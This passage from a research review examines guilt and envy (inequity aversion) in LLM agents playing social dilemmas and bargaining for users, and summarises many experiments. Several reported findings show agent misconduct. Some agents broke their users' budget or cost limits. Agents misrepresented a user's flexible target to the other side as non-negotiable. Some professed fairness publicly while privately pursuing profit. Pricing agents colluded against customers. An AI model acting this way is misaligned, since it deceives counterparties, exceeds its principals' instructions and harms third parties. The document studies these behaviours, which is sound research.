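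Guilt can go wrong in the same way. Demir and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner always serves five extra years for an earlier conviction. If that prisoner betrays a partner who stays silent, the betrayer serves five years and the partner three. A guilt-prone partner who compared only the raw sentences would feel guilty toward the person who had just exploited them. The researchers' main remedy is to measure each agent's result against the range of results that agent could get. With this and some related changes, both types of agent cooperated in Harvest and used the beam less.

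*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that LLM agents cooperated when their valuations were close and switched abruptly to selfish play when the valuations were far apart. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol in variants of Cleanup and Harvest, without building either aversion into the agents. In a mixed group, one cooperative agent kept the water clean even though this left it worse off, but it could not save the orchard.

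### A cooperator, an exploiter and a copy

With only two players, the effects of the two weights are easier to separate. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, works out when a player with a given α and β cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma in which both choose at once. The answer depends on q, the probability that the player assigns to the other's cooperation. With the payoffs from Chen and colleagues' experiment (45 points each for mutual cooperation, 15 each for mutual defection, and 90 against 10 when only one player defects), a player cooperates if

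qβ − (1 − q)α ≥ 0.5625q + 0.0625(1 − q)

If the other player is certain to cooperate, q is 1 and α drops out, so only guilt matters, and the threshold is again a β of about 0.56. If the other player is certain to defect, q is 0 and the left side is zero or negative, so no player cooperates, however strong its guilt.

A player with a β of 0.67 and an α of 0.18 that is unsure what the other will do cooperates if it thinks the other is at least 69 percent likely to cooperate. That threshold would be 37 percent with no envy (an α of 0) and 97 percent with an α of 4. An agent with low envy is therefore quicker to trust a stranger, so an exploiter can take advantage of it without seeming very trustworthy.

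The same problem arises when an agent plays a copy of itself, which matters because two people may well send agents built on the same model to deal with each other. Two copies with high guilt can both cooperate or both defect, depending on what each expects the other to do. The result changes for envious agents if the players can punish each other. Suppose that after seeing the outcome, a player can give up 0.2 points for each point it takes from the other. A cheated player with an α of 4 would give up 20 points to take 100, leaving both at −10, while one with an α of 0.18 would give up nothing.

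| Agent | Against a sure cooperator | Against a known exploiter | Against a copy, no punishment | Against a copy, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty (β 0.67, α 0.18) | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates if at least 69% confident | Cooperates if at least 69% confident |
| Envious (β 0, α 4) | Defects | Defects | Defects | Cooperates if at least 31% confident |
| Guilty and envious (β 0.67, α 4) | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates if at least 97% confident | Cooperates if at least 31% confident |
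| Selfish (β 0, α 0) | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |

An agent with high guilt and low envy therefore makes a good partner for a reliable cooperator, and a better one if it moves second, because it can then see what the other player did. As Fehr and Schmidt point out, even a selfish first player should cooperate with such an agent, because cooperation brings 45 points in return and defection only 15.

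The same agent is a poor partner when others can hide their intentions. An exploiter that passes for a cooperator keeps its 90 points, because punishing it would take more points than the guilty agent is willing to give up. Against an agent with the same guilt and an α of 4, the same deception leaves the exploiter with −10, less than the 15 it would get by defecting openly. An exploiter that can tell the two agents apart will choose the one with less envy.

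## Whether measured fairness predicts play in social dilemmas

Researchers usually estimate the guilt weight β and the envy weight α from single choices, such as one gift in a dictator game. In a social dilemma, the outcome also depends on what the other players do, often over many rounds. The weights help someone choose a cooperative agent only if they predict play in these dilemmas, and so far they predict it poorly. In the most thorough test, three models valued another person's payoff as much as their own in choice tasks but gave it almost no weight in dilemmas.

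A "reliable cooperator" may mean an agent that cooperates by default, one that keeps cooperating when a partner exploits it, or one that behaves consistently across settings. Most experiments measure the first of these. Repeated games against fixed opponents also show how a model responds after a partner defects, and a few studies test the same model on several tasks to see whether it behaves consistently. An agent can have one of these traits without the others, since one that always defects is consistent across settings but never cooperates.

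### From choice tasks to dilemmas

Abels and colleagues gave Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B three social dilemmas in addition to the fifteen choice tasks described earlier. In six of the choice tasks, the model divides tokens with another person. The other nine involve environmental choices, such as whether to give up tokens to retire pollution permits. In each dilemma, the model plays one to five rounds with a scripted partner. Each player gets 10 tokens a round and chooses a number from 0 to 10.

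In the public goods game, the number is a contribution, and a contributed token can be worth more or less to the partner than to the contributor. In the collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contribution is below a threshold. In the common-pool dilemma, the number is a player's effort in harvesting a shared resource. More effort by either player lowers the return on all effort, and the resource collapses if the players take too much.

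The researchers drew 500 scenarios for each game, varying the returns, the number of rounds, the partner's rule and the players' starting wealth. They ran 100 of them ten times and the rest once. The prompt gave the partner's exact rule, so the model didn't have to predict whether the partner would cooperate.

A low contribution can still have several causes. If the partner copies the model's last choice, a selfish model that looks ahead will contribute so that the partner contributes in the next round, but a selfish model that considers only the current round will not. Abels and colleagues therefore estimate preferences and planning errors together. Their formula scores an outcome by the model's own payoff, the partner's payoff, the gap between the two and the effect on the environment. Other parameters describe how much the model discounts later rounds, how often it ignores them, how consistently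 it picks the best-scoring action, how strongly it tends to repeat its last action and how often it chooses at random.

In the choice tasks, all three models gave the other person's payoff about as much weight as their own when they had no persona. In every dilemma, almost all the weight they gave to money was on their own payoff. They also gave the environment less weight in the dilemmas than in the choice tasks. The weight on the payoff gap was close to zero in both settings.

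The public goods game shows how different the two sets of weights are. If a contributed token returns 0.6 to the contributor and gives 0.8 to the partner, the contributor loses 0.4 per token. A model that weights both payoffs equally should still contribute everything, while a model that weights only its own payoff should contribute nothing, at least in the last round. Muse and Qwen ended the last round with high payoffs for themselves and low ones for the partner, but the weights from the choice tasks predicted a more even result. Gemma showed the same pattern more weakly.

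The last round gives the best comparison because the model has no later rounds to plan for. Across all three games and all three models, last-round choices earned the model more than the choice tasks predicted. Short-sighted planning therefore can't explain the gap, and neither can pessimism about the partner, because the model already knew the partner's rule.

In some social dilemmas, a partner can do well even when the model is selfish, so an observer who sees only the partner's earnings might mistake self-interest for generosity. In the collective-risk dilemma, a selfish model that faces a 90 percent risk of losing everything it kept should contribute up to 9 of its 10 tokens to reach the threshold, which also protects the partner. In the common-pool dilemma, a selfish player limits its own effort because crowding reduces its return.

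In the fits for the three models, β falls from about 0.5 in the choice tasks to about zero in the dilemmas. This may be because the recipient in a choice task is passive, while the partner in a dilemma receives 10 tokens a round and can act in its own interest. Nunnari and Pozzi's pooled β is also lower for strategic games than for individual choices, so people too seem less generous when the other party makes decisions.

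This experiment can't show whether guilt or envy carries over better, because Abels and colleagues give the other player's payoff the same weight whether that player is ahead or behind. The fall in guilt (β) from 0.5 to about zero and the rise in envy (α) from −0.5 to about zero both come from a change in that one weight.

### What carries over from one dilemma to another

Play in one dilemma was a better predictor of play in another. To test this, Abels and colleagues gave the models 24 personas, ranging from someone who cares only about their own payoff to someone who cares only about equality or the environment. They estimated each model's preferences and planning errors in one game, then used the same estimates to predict its choices in the other two.

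They compared these predictions with a benchmark that used the persona's instructions and assumed perfect play. In most comparisons, predictions based on estimates from another game matched the model's actual choice at least as often as the benchmark did. The exceptions were predictions of Qwen's play in the common-pool dilemma, and of Muse's play in the public goods game from its play in the common-pool dilemma. Estimates from the collective-risk dilemma were the most useful, perhaps because that game shares features with the other two. Contributing has an immediate cost, as in the public goods game, and the players can prevent a shared loss, as in the common-pool dilemma.

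However, a persona's instructions appear in the prompt for every game, so good predictions from one game to the next may show only that a model follows the same instructions twice, rather than that it has a stable preference of its own. There is less evidence about the models' own preferences, mainly the finding that all three gave the partner's payoff almost no weight in any dilemma when they had no persona.

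The models could also consider a partner when told to. In the dilemmas, the estimated share of concern for the partner averaged 0.05 when the persona instructions gave no importance to other people's payoffs and 0.93 when they gave importance only to those payoffs. The choice tasks separated these personas equally well, with shares of 0.01 and 0.96. A choice task can therefore detect a large difference created by a persona prompt, even though it badly overstates how generous the same model will be without one.

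The dilemmas were short, the model was told the rules its partners followed, and each game had only one description. Abels and colleagues did not test whether the estimates predict play against a partner that adapts or hides its intentions.

### Gifts, thresholds and dilemma choices

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) is mainly about reasoning, but its results allow a simpler check because they include both the usual measures of guilt and envy and choices in dilemmas. Li and Shirado ran six games on ten models, 100 times each.

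Three of the games test cooperation. In the dictator game, one player divides 100 points with another. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can keep 100 points or give them to the other, who receives double. In the public goods game, four players each keep 100 points or put them into a pot, which is doubled and split equally among them. The other three games test punishment. In the ultimatum game, the responder states the lowest offer it will accept. In second-party punishment, the model has given a partner 50 points, which doubled, and received nothing back, and it can spend points to take 30 from the partner. In third-party punishment, it can spend points to take 30 from someone who harmed a stranger.

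The table shows five of the six results as percentages. "Thinking" marks the version of a model that reasons at length before answering, as DeepSeek-R1 and o1 also do.

| Model | Dictator gift | Cooperates, prisoner's dilemma | Contributes, public goods | Ultimatum threshold | Punishes a partner who gave nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 95 | 96 | 10 | 13 |
| o1 | 42 | 16 | 20 | 7 | 4 |
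| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 96 | 100 | 9 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking | 30 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49 | 3 | 23 | 10 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 79 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41 | 100 | 99 | 20 | 92 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 32 | 96 | 93 | 22 | 74 |
| Qwen3-30B | 50 | 100 | 64 | 28 | 96 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 10 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 57 |

Models that gave more in the dictator game tended to cooperate more in the prisoner's dilemma (a correlation of about 0.54), though with ten models this could be chance. The clearest exception was DeepSeek-V3, which gave away half the money but cooperated only 3 times in 100.

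A stable β could still explain DeepSeek-V3's choices, because the decision to cooperate depends on a belief about what the other player will do, while a dictator's decision doesn't. With a β of 0.5, and the α of 0.125 that its ultimatum threshold implies, a player should cooperate in this prisoner's dilemma only if the partner is at least 73 percent likely to do the same. DeepSeek-V3 may have predicted that its partner would defect, but Li and Shirado didn't ask what the models predicted.

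Beliefs can't explain the contributions of the thinking version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In this public goods game, each point contributed returns half a point to the contributor, so only a player with a β above 0.5 would contribute, and such a player would give half in the dictator game. Claude gave 32 percent in the dictator game but contributed 93 times in 100 in the public goods game. This may reflect a preference for a larger total payoff, since contributing raises the total but giving in the dictator game doesn't. Reputation may also have played a role, because the prompts left open whether the players would meet again.

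Ultimatum thresholds predicted punishment no better. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both had an average threshold of 10 percent, and therefore the same α, but GPT-4o punished the partner who gave nothing in 13 of 100 trials and DeepSeek-V3 in 90. This is a serious failure for the usual measure of envy, because a high α matters in a group mainly by making the threat of punishment believable.

### Reasoning before choosing

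In each of the five pairs of models, the one that reasoned at length was less generous in all three cooperation games. The drop was large for the OpenAI, Google and Qwen models, but only a few points for Claude in the two dilemmas.

Reasoning usually reduced punishment of a selfish partner as well, but its effect was less consistent when models punished on a stranger's behalf. The rate of such punishment fell from 98 percent in GPT-4o to 59 percent in o1, but rose slightly from DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 also demanded twice as much as DeepSeek-V3 in the ultimatum game.

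The paired models may differ in training as well as reasoning. To isolate reasoning, Li and Shirado asked GPT-4o to reason in a set number of steps before choosing in the public goods game. It cooperated in 96 percent of trials without the steps and in 33 percent with fifteen steps. Asking it to review its first answer cut cooperation by more than half. In one five-step trial, the model listed the consequences of each option, compared them and ended by maximizing self-interest, although it could have interpreted its goal differently.

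Li and Shirado compare this with experiments in which people cooperated more when they had to decide quickly. For a language model, a likely alternative explanation is that step-by-step analysis of this game resembles a textbook solution, which is to contribute nothing.

More reasoning can go with either less or more cooperation. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025), groups of seven agents played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, agents chose whether to join a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group without those options, and how many of their 20 tokens to contribute rather than keep. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average and GPT-4o contributed 13.7, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. But o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings, with 9.3 tokens at low, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at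 high.

The extra contributions didn't make o3-mini's groups better off. At the high setting, its agents earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. They punished almost as often as they rewarded, and each punishment took one token from the punisher and three from the target.

GPT-4o agents rewarded one another and almost never punished, whereas people in the 2006 experiment on which the game is based punished more than they rewarded. A reward leaves the group's total unchanged, since the giver loses one token and the receiver gains one, but it doesn't reduce a free rider's earnings as punishment does. A group of GPT-4o agents can cooperate without much envy as long as nobody is determined to free ride.

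### Cooperating by default

Affonso measured how often 25 models cooperated in repeated dilemmas, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Most of the games lasted ten rounds. Average cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate in about 37 percent of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, which is roughly the middle of that range.

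The two extremes aren't strictly comparable. Claude Opus 4.6 and the eight other larger models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. GPT-5 Nano and the other smaller models also played one another, with five trials each. Still, GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1 percent of the time even when its partner had just cooperated, so harsher opponents can't explain much of the difference.

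Some small open models cooperate more than people do. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared five model families with human players. Falcon, Gemma and Qwen models cooperated almost all the time, and Llama stayed above the human rate for most rounds. Phi was the least cooperative. People cooperated more when they kept the same opponent, as one would expect if they were building a relationship, but the models as a group cooperated more when opponents changed.

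The last round of a repeated game is a useful test of guilt because no one can retaliate afterwards. In the standard version of Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If the partner will cooperate in the last round, a player should prefer to cooperate only if 3 > 5 − 5β, which means the guilt parameter β must be above 0.4.

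| Model | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | below 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in the first round 87 percent of the time and more often than not in round nine, then always defected in round ten. A selfish player who wants others to keep cooperating would do the same, so its high default cooperation rate is not evidence of guilt. Claude Opus 4.6 kept cooperating in most final rounds, where people usually cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time. This fits a β above 0.4, but Affonso notes that the model may not have reasoned backward from the end of the game.

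### Cooperating when exploited

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro almost always stopped cooperating after a partner defected. A user who fears exploitation would welcome this, but it isn't evidence of an envy weight. Defecting against a defector earns more than cooperating, so a selfish player would do it as well as an envious one.

Unlike the other models, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its partner defected (22 percent of the time) than after its partner cooperated (14 percent). An opponent that noticed this would have a reason to defect.

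Li and Shirado had GPT-4o and o1 agents play ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four. The GPT-4o agents started out cooperating at a high rate, regardless of who else was in the group. They cooperated less after seeing o1 agents keep their points, and their cooperation fell faster in groups with more o1 agents. The o1 agents became slightly more cooperative but tended to earn more than the GPT-4o agents in their groups, at the group's expense, as free riders do among people. Groups of four GPT-4o agents gained 3,932 points over ten rounds, out of a possible 4,000, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 agents.

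Other researchers have had models write a whole strategy in advance instead of choosing round by round. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to each write 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models turned these into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds. Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated populations of twelve agents in which the more successful attitudes spread until only one attitude was left.

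With equal numbers of each attitude at the start, the cooperative attitude won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. The models wrote aggressive strategies whenever the prompt asked for them, so this result shows which attitude succeeds, not a model's default. The neutral strategies are better evidence of that default, and under the plainest prompt they cooperated with one another in 88 to 100 percent of rounds.

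The cooperative strategies were also hard to exploit under that prompt. When Claude's aggressive strategies played its cooperative ones, the aggressive ones averaged 1.893 points a round and the cooperative ones 1.890. Both scored less than the 3 points a round that mutual cooperation gives, because the cooperative strategies retaliated.

Retaliation is risky when players make mistakes, because a mistake can make an honest partner look like an exploiter. Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the simulations with a 10 percent chance that any move would flip, and aggression won more often for every combination of model and prompt. When eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive, aggression won 12 to 65 percent of the time without mistakes and 52 to 77 percent with them. If attitudes spread by chance alone, it would win 67 percent of the time.

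### Acting alike across settings

Some of these strategies became easier to exploit when one of Zúñiga Bolívar's prompts disguised the prisoner's dilemma as a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation. Under this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperative strategies averaged 0.99 points against its aggressive ones, which averaged 1.80. Always defecting would have guaranteed the cooperative side at least 1 point. Claude Sonnet 4.6's strategies also became easier to exploit, though less so, while GPT-5.4 Mini's did not. Models may retaliate reliably in a recognizable game but fail to protect themselves in a business story with the same payoffs.

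Instructions can matter even more. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* studied Google's Gemini Pro in two games. In the first, agents bid for shares of a resource. In equilibrium, two agents that each value the whole resource at 2 would each bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. If both cut their bids to 0.1, each still gets half the resource but earns 0.9.

Agents told to maximize their profit for the current round settled on the equilibrium. When the prompt mentioned many rounds but gave no further advice, they changed their actions slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started. They cooperated well when a third prompt explained that lower bids would help everyone and told them to signal cooperation, match it and punish exploitation. The agents often appealed to fairness in their written reasoning, but the third prompt had already given them much of the strategy.

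The second game was a Cournot game, in which two producers choose quantities and the price is 15 minus their total. Each earns its quantity times the price. In equilibrium both produce 5 and earn 25, but each would earn about 28 if both produced 3.75. One agent cut its output to 4 in the second round, which lowered its earnings by one point and raised its rival's by five. The rival responded by cutting its own output to 4, and both reached 3.75 by the fifth round.

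The experimenters then made the rival overproduce. The agent raised its output to 5, and went back to 3.75 when the rival made amends by producing less. The paper models the increase with a penalty on unequal output, which it calls inequity aversion. But 5 is also the equilibrium quantity, and a selfish player in a repeated game could return to it to punish the rival. Near the end, the agent began to overproduce too, and in the last round it chose the most profitable quantity for itself. The penalty, like the formula Abels and colleagues use, treats being above and being below the other player alike, so it can't separate advantageous from disadvantageous inequity aversion.

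An agent that cooperates in every setting would also harm people outside the game here, because it would collude with the other producer. Two producers who agree to produce less raise the price for their customers, as the GPT-4o agents did in Chen and colleagues' pricing experiment.

It isn't always sensible for players to act the same way in different games. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* tested models in two versions of the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop the game or pass. If nobody ever stops, both players get nothing in one version and share equally in the other. Most models chose much the same way in both. GPT-5.1 always passed when the game ended in an equal split, but when it ended in nothing, it became much more likely to stop in the second half. This change was sensible, because if both players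 had kept passing, they would have ended up with nothing.

Knowing a model's maker does not let us reliably predict how its next version will behave. In Affonso's experiments, cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, while the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3. Anyone who relies on an agent to cooperate would need to test it again after each upgrade in a dilemma that resembles the work it will do.

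## What the asymmetry means when agents bargain for people

An agent that bargains for a user gives away that user's money when it acts on guilt, and it can lose the user a deal when it acts on envy. Some, but not all, of the models Araujo and Uhlig tested were less generous with a user's money than with their own. How much the user loses from the agent's guilt or envy also depends on the agent on the other side.

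### Dividing a surplus of 100

Suppose a seller would accept anything above $100 for a bicycle, and a buyer would pay up to $200. A deal at any price in between creates a surplus of $100, and the price determines how they split it. Each uses an agent to bargain. The seller's agent names one price, the buyer's agent accepts or refuses it, and both agents know both limits.

The guilty agent has low envy and high guilt, with the weights that Chen and colleagues estimated for GPT-4o (α = 0.18, β = 0.67). The human-pattern agent has Nunnari and Pozzi's pooled averages (α = 0.467, β = 0.331). A guilty seller proposes an equal split because its β is above 0.5. A human-pattern seller offers the least that the buyer will accept, which is α/(1 + 2α) of the surplus, where α is the buyer's envy weight. With a $100 surplus, that is $24 for a human-pattern buyer and $13 for a guilty one.

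| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Price | Seller gains | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | Guilty | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Human pattern | Human pattern | $176 | $76 | $24 |
| Guilty | Human pattern | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Human pattern | Guilty | $187 | $87 | $13 |

If each side names the price half the time, two users with the same kind of agent average $50 each. In a mixed pair, the guilty agent's user averages $32 and the other user $68. Lowering the agent's guilt to the human level would recover about $13 of that $18 loss, and raising its envy to the human level would recover about $5.

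Envy helps a user only if the other side expects the buyer to refuse low offers. If the seller's agent misjudges what the buyer will accept and offers $20, a human-pattern buyer refuses and its user gets nothing, while a guilty buyer would have taken the $20. People in real ultimatum games usually offer more than 24 percent, partly because they don't know what the other person will accept.

### What people expect of a delegate

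*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* reports two experiments from autumn 2025 on how people think an LLM should behave when someone delegates a decision to it. Participants rated how socially appropriate each possible choice was and earned a bonus if their rating matched the most common one in their group, which gave them a reason to report the shared norm rather than their own opinion.

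In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated every whole-pound split of £10 that a dictator could choose, on a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). For half of them the dictator was a person, and for the other half it was an LLM acting for a person. Both groups rated the equal split highest, but participants rated the LLM's choice lower than a person's for every gift from £0 to £7. The largest difference was 0.21, for a gift of £4.

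The researchers conclude that people particularly dislike stinginess from an LLM. That is true in comparison with large gifts, since participants rated gifts of £8 or more about the same from either dictator. However, they also rated the equal split 0.20 lower when it came from an LLM, a larger drop than for most of the selfish splits. People may partly object to an LLM dividing the money at all.

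In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was for a responder in the ultimatum game to refuse each offer. One group read about two people, another about an LLM that made the offer for someone, and a third about an LLM that answered for someone. The ratings did not differ significantly between a person refusing and an LLM refusing. So people seem willing to let an agent turn down an unfair offer, even though the refusal costs its user money.

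Who made the offer mattered only when the offer was above half. Participants found it more acceptable, by 0.12 to 0.17 points, to refuse 6 or more out of 10 if the offer came from an LLM. The researchers suggest that people think such an offer is unfair to the person whose money the LLM is giving away. By that standard, Llama 3.2's advice that a user give away all of $10 would be unfair to the user. But this explanation fits the first experiment poorly, because participants there objected no more to an LLM giving away £8 of someone's money than to a person doing so. People may instead see a very generous offer from a machine as a mistake that the responder shouldn't exploit.

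People's behavior may also differ from what they call appropriate. In an experiment by Borthakur and colleagues, people refused low offers from an AI more often than low offers from a person, but they refused high offers from an AI less often. If that holds generally, an agent that makes low offers is more likely to be refused than its user would be. However, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues found little difference between human and algorithmic opponents. The participants who rated the LLMs also weren't their users, so their ratings show what onlookers expect, which may not be what people want from an agent that spends their money.

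### Agents that accept poor terms

Researchers have let agents trade with one another in thousands of simulated deals and 186 real ones. Some of these agents accepted terms that left their users worse off than having no deal, and in most of these cases neither kind of inequity aversion can be the reason.

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine models bargained over 50 real products, including electronics, cars and houses. The models were o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Each model bought from and sold to every model, including itself, with five buyer budgets per product, for a total of 20,250 negotiations. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. Buyers were prompted to stay within budget, and sellers were prompted never to sell below cost.

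The weaker models often broke these rules. Qwen2.5 7B exceeded its budget in 11.8 percent of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9 percent as a seller, compared with 1.7 and 0.5 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Guilt can't explain the sales below cost, though they may look generous. A seller that loses money while the buyer gains is already behind, so the Fehr–Schmidt formula predicts that it will refuse, whatever weights it puts on guilt and envy.

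*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) found similar errors in a harder game. The full study covered 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on the size of an order and a total payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. When the models played copies of themselves, the three weakest agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, while the three strongest, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, never did. In about four fifths of the loss-making contracts, the buyer had agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn, which suggests a miscalculation.

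In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, buyers with more to spend also got smaller discounts. The largest and smallest average discounts across budgets differed by almost 9 percentage points. Part of this gap probably comes from the setup, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only buy at a discount. But Zhu and colleagues also saw buyers with large budgets accept a price as soon as they could afford it, and some paid more than the retail price after telling the seller their budget. Guilt could cause this if an agent treats its budget as the product's value to the user, but it is more likely that the agents treated the limit in their prompt as a target.

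In other markets, the order of the offers determines who gains. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which agents represented up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent looked for the cheapest restaurant or contractor that met every requirement. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and several small open models, and each experiment ran five times.

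GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got their customers close to the largest possible gain when the market showed each agent the three best matches. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results didn't help. In the larger restaurant market, increasing the number of results from three to a hundred cut the customers' total gain by 4 percent with GPT-4o and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

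All the models strongly favored the first proposal to arrive, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time and seldom choosing the third. In an ultimatum game, an agent that took the first acceptable offer would appear to have an α near zero, but here its choice is not evidence of how it values fairness. The business that replies fastest gains, and the customer loses whenever a better offer would have come later.

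### Agents that press an advantage

Stronger models usually got better terms than weaker ones. DeepSeek-R1 got an average of 6 percent off the retail price when it bought from itself and 17 percent off when it bought from GPT-3.5. Zhu and colleagues write that GPT-3.5 earned 14 percent less as a seller than DeepSeek-R1 did. That figure measures the drop in sale price, so the drop in profit must have been larger. Weak buyers lost less than weak sellers, paying DeepSeek-R1 only 1 to 2 percent more than DeepSeek-R1 paid when it bought from itself.

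Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found a similar advantage with real goods. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then traded without human involvement. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. Everyone in that market had Claude Opus 4.5 as their agent. Anthropic also ran three comparison markets, and in two of them each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

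For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in markets where the median price was $12. The employees didn't notice the difference and rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

These gaps most likely reflect differences in skill. Zhu and colleagues tested six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the larger ones got better terms as buyers and as sellers. Lower guilt in larger models would produce the same pattern, and neither team measured guilt. But weaker models also broke their own users' limits more often, and of these two explanations, only skill accounts for that.

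A user who takes part in the negotiation can also make an agent press harder. Pan and colleagues found that the side with an interactive user earned 36 percent more in a simple buying and selling game, and 14 percent more on average over seven games. Agents with a user conceded in smaller steps. They also presented the user's flexible wishes as fixed demands in 17 percent of negotiations, compared with 3 percent without a user. One user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side it was non-negotiable.

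### The same agent in two roles

An agent that bargains hard as a buyer may accept poor terms as a seller. Liang and Xu had the three strongest models bargain with each other 1,440 times, and every negotiation ended in a deal. The table gives each model's average share of the surplus. Qwen3-Max's share as a buyer is derived from the shares that the other two models kept when they sold to it.

| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller |
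|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Max | 60% | 27% |

All three models did better as buyers, perhaps because only the buyer knew the demand, but the difference was much larger for Qwen3-Max. When it played against itself, the buyer took 91 percent of the surplus. This result shows no sign of either aversion, because a buyer with a high β would have kept less and a seller with a high α would not have accepted so little.

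In the same experiments, the result that looks most like fairness is that the models split the surplus more evenly than theory predicts. Liang and Xu told both agents how much of its payoff each side would lose with every round of delay. The side that loses more by waiting should settle for less. When the buyer lost 60 percent a round and the seller 10 percent, the buyer's equilibrium share of the surplus was 13 percent, but the models playing as buyers got 40 percent. When these losses were reversed, the buyer's equilibrium share was 91 percent, but the models got 71 percent.

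In both cases the stronger side took less than it could have. This could happen because the stronger side was averse to being ahead or because the weaker side was averse to being behind. But an agent that noticed who was more impatient, without working out how much that was worth, would also end up nearer the middle. The agents' messages don't show which explanation is right, because some agents appealed to fairness in public while reasoning privately about their own profit. Similar results can also come from different motives, as they did for the people and LLMs in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*.

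### Whose sense of fairness

Developers have to decide whether a bargaining agent should have its own fairness preferences or adopt its user's. Liang and Xu favor adopting the user's. They care whether agents advance the economic interests of the people they represent, not whether agents bargain as people do.

In the bicycle example, a guilty agent is too generous as a seller and too tolerant as a buyer by the user's own standards. Suppose the seller has the average human weights but uses a guilty agent, which proposes an equal split and brings in $50. A human-pattern agent could have brought in $76, which is worth about $59 to the seller after subtracting the guilt of taking the larger share. A buyer with the same weights who sends a guilty agent may end up with $13 out of $100, a deal the buyer would rather have refused.

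People's preferences also vary too much for one setting to suit everybody, and they depend on who the other party is. One participant in Project Deal asked for a friendly approach because the other traders were coworkers. The same person might feel no guilt about getting a bargain from a large retailer.

Getting these preferences into the agent is harder. In Project Deal, people who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't get significantly better prices. Their goods sold for about $6 more, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. The agents evidently acted more on the number than on the requested bargaining style. Liang and Xu likewise found that the stated cost of delay, also a number in the prompt, influenced the split more than any other factor they varied, though all the factors together explained only about 15 percent of the differences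 in buyers' shares. A user might therefore do better by giving an agent two numbers, the smallest share to accept and the price at which to stop pushing, than by asking it to be fair.

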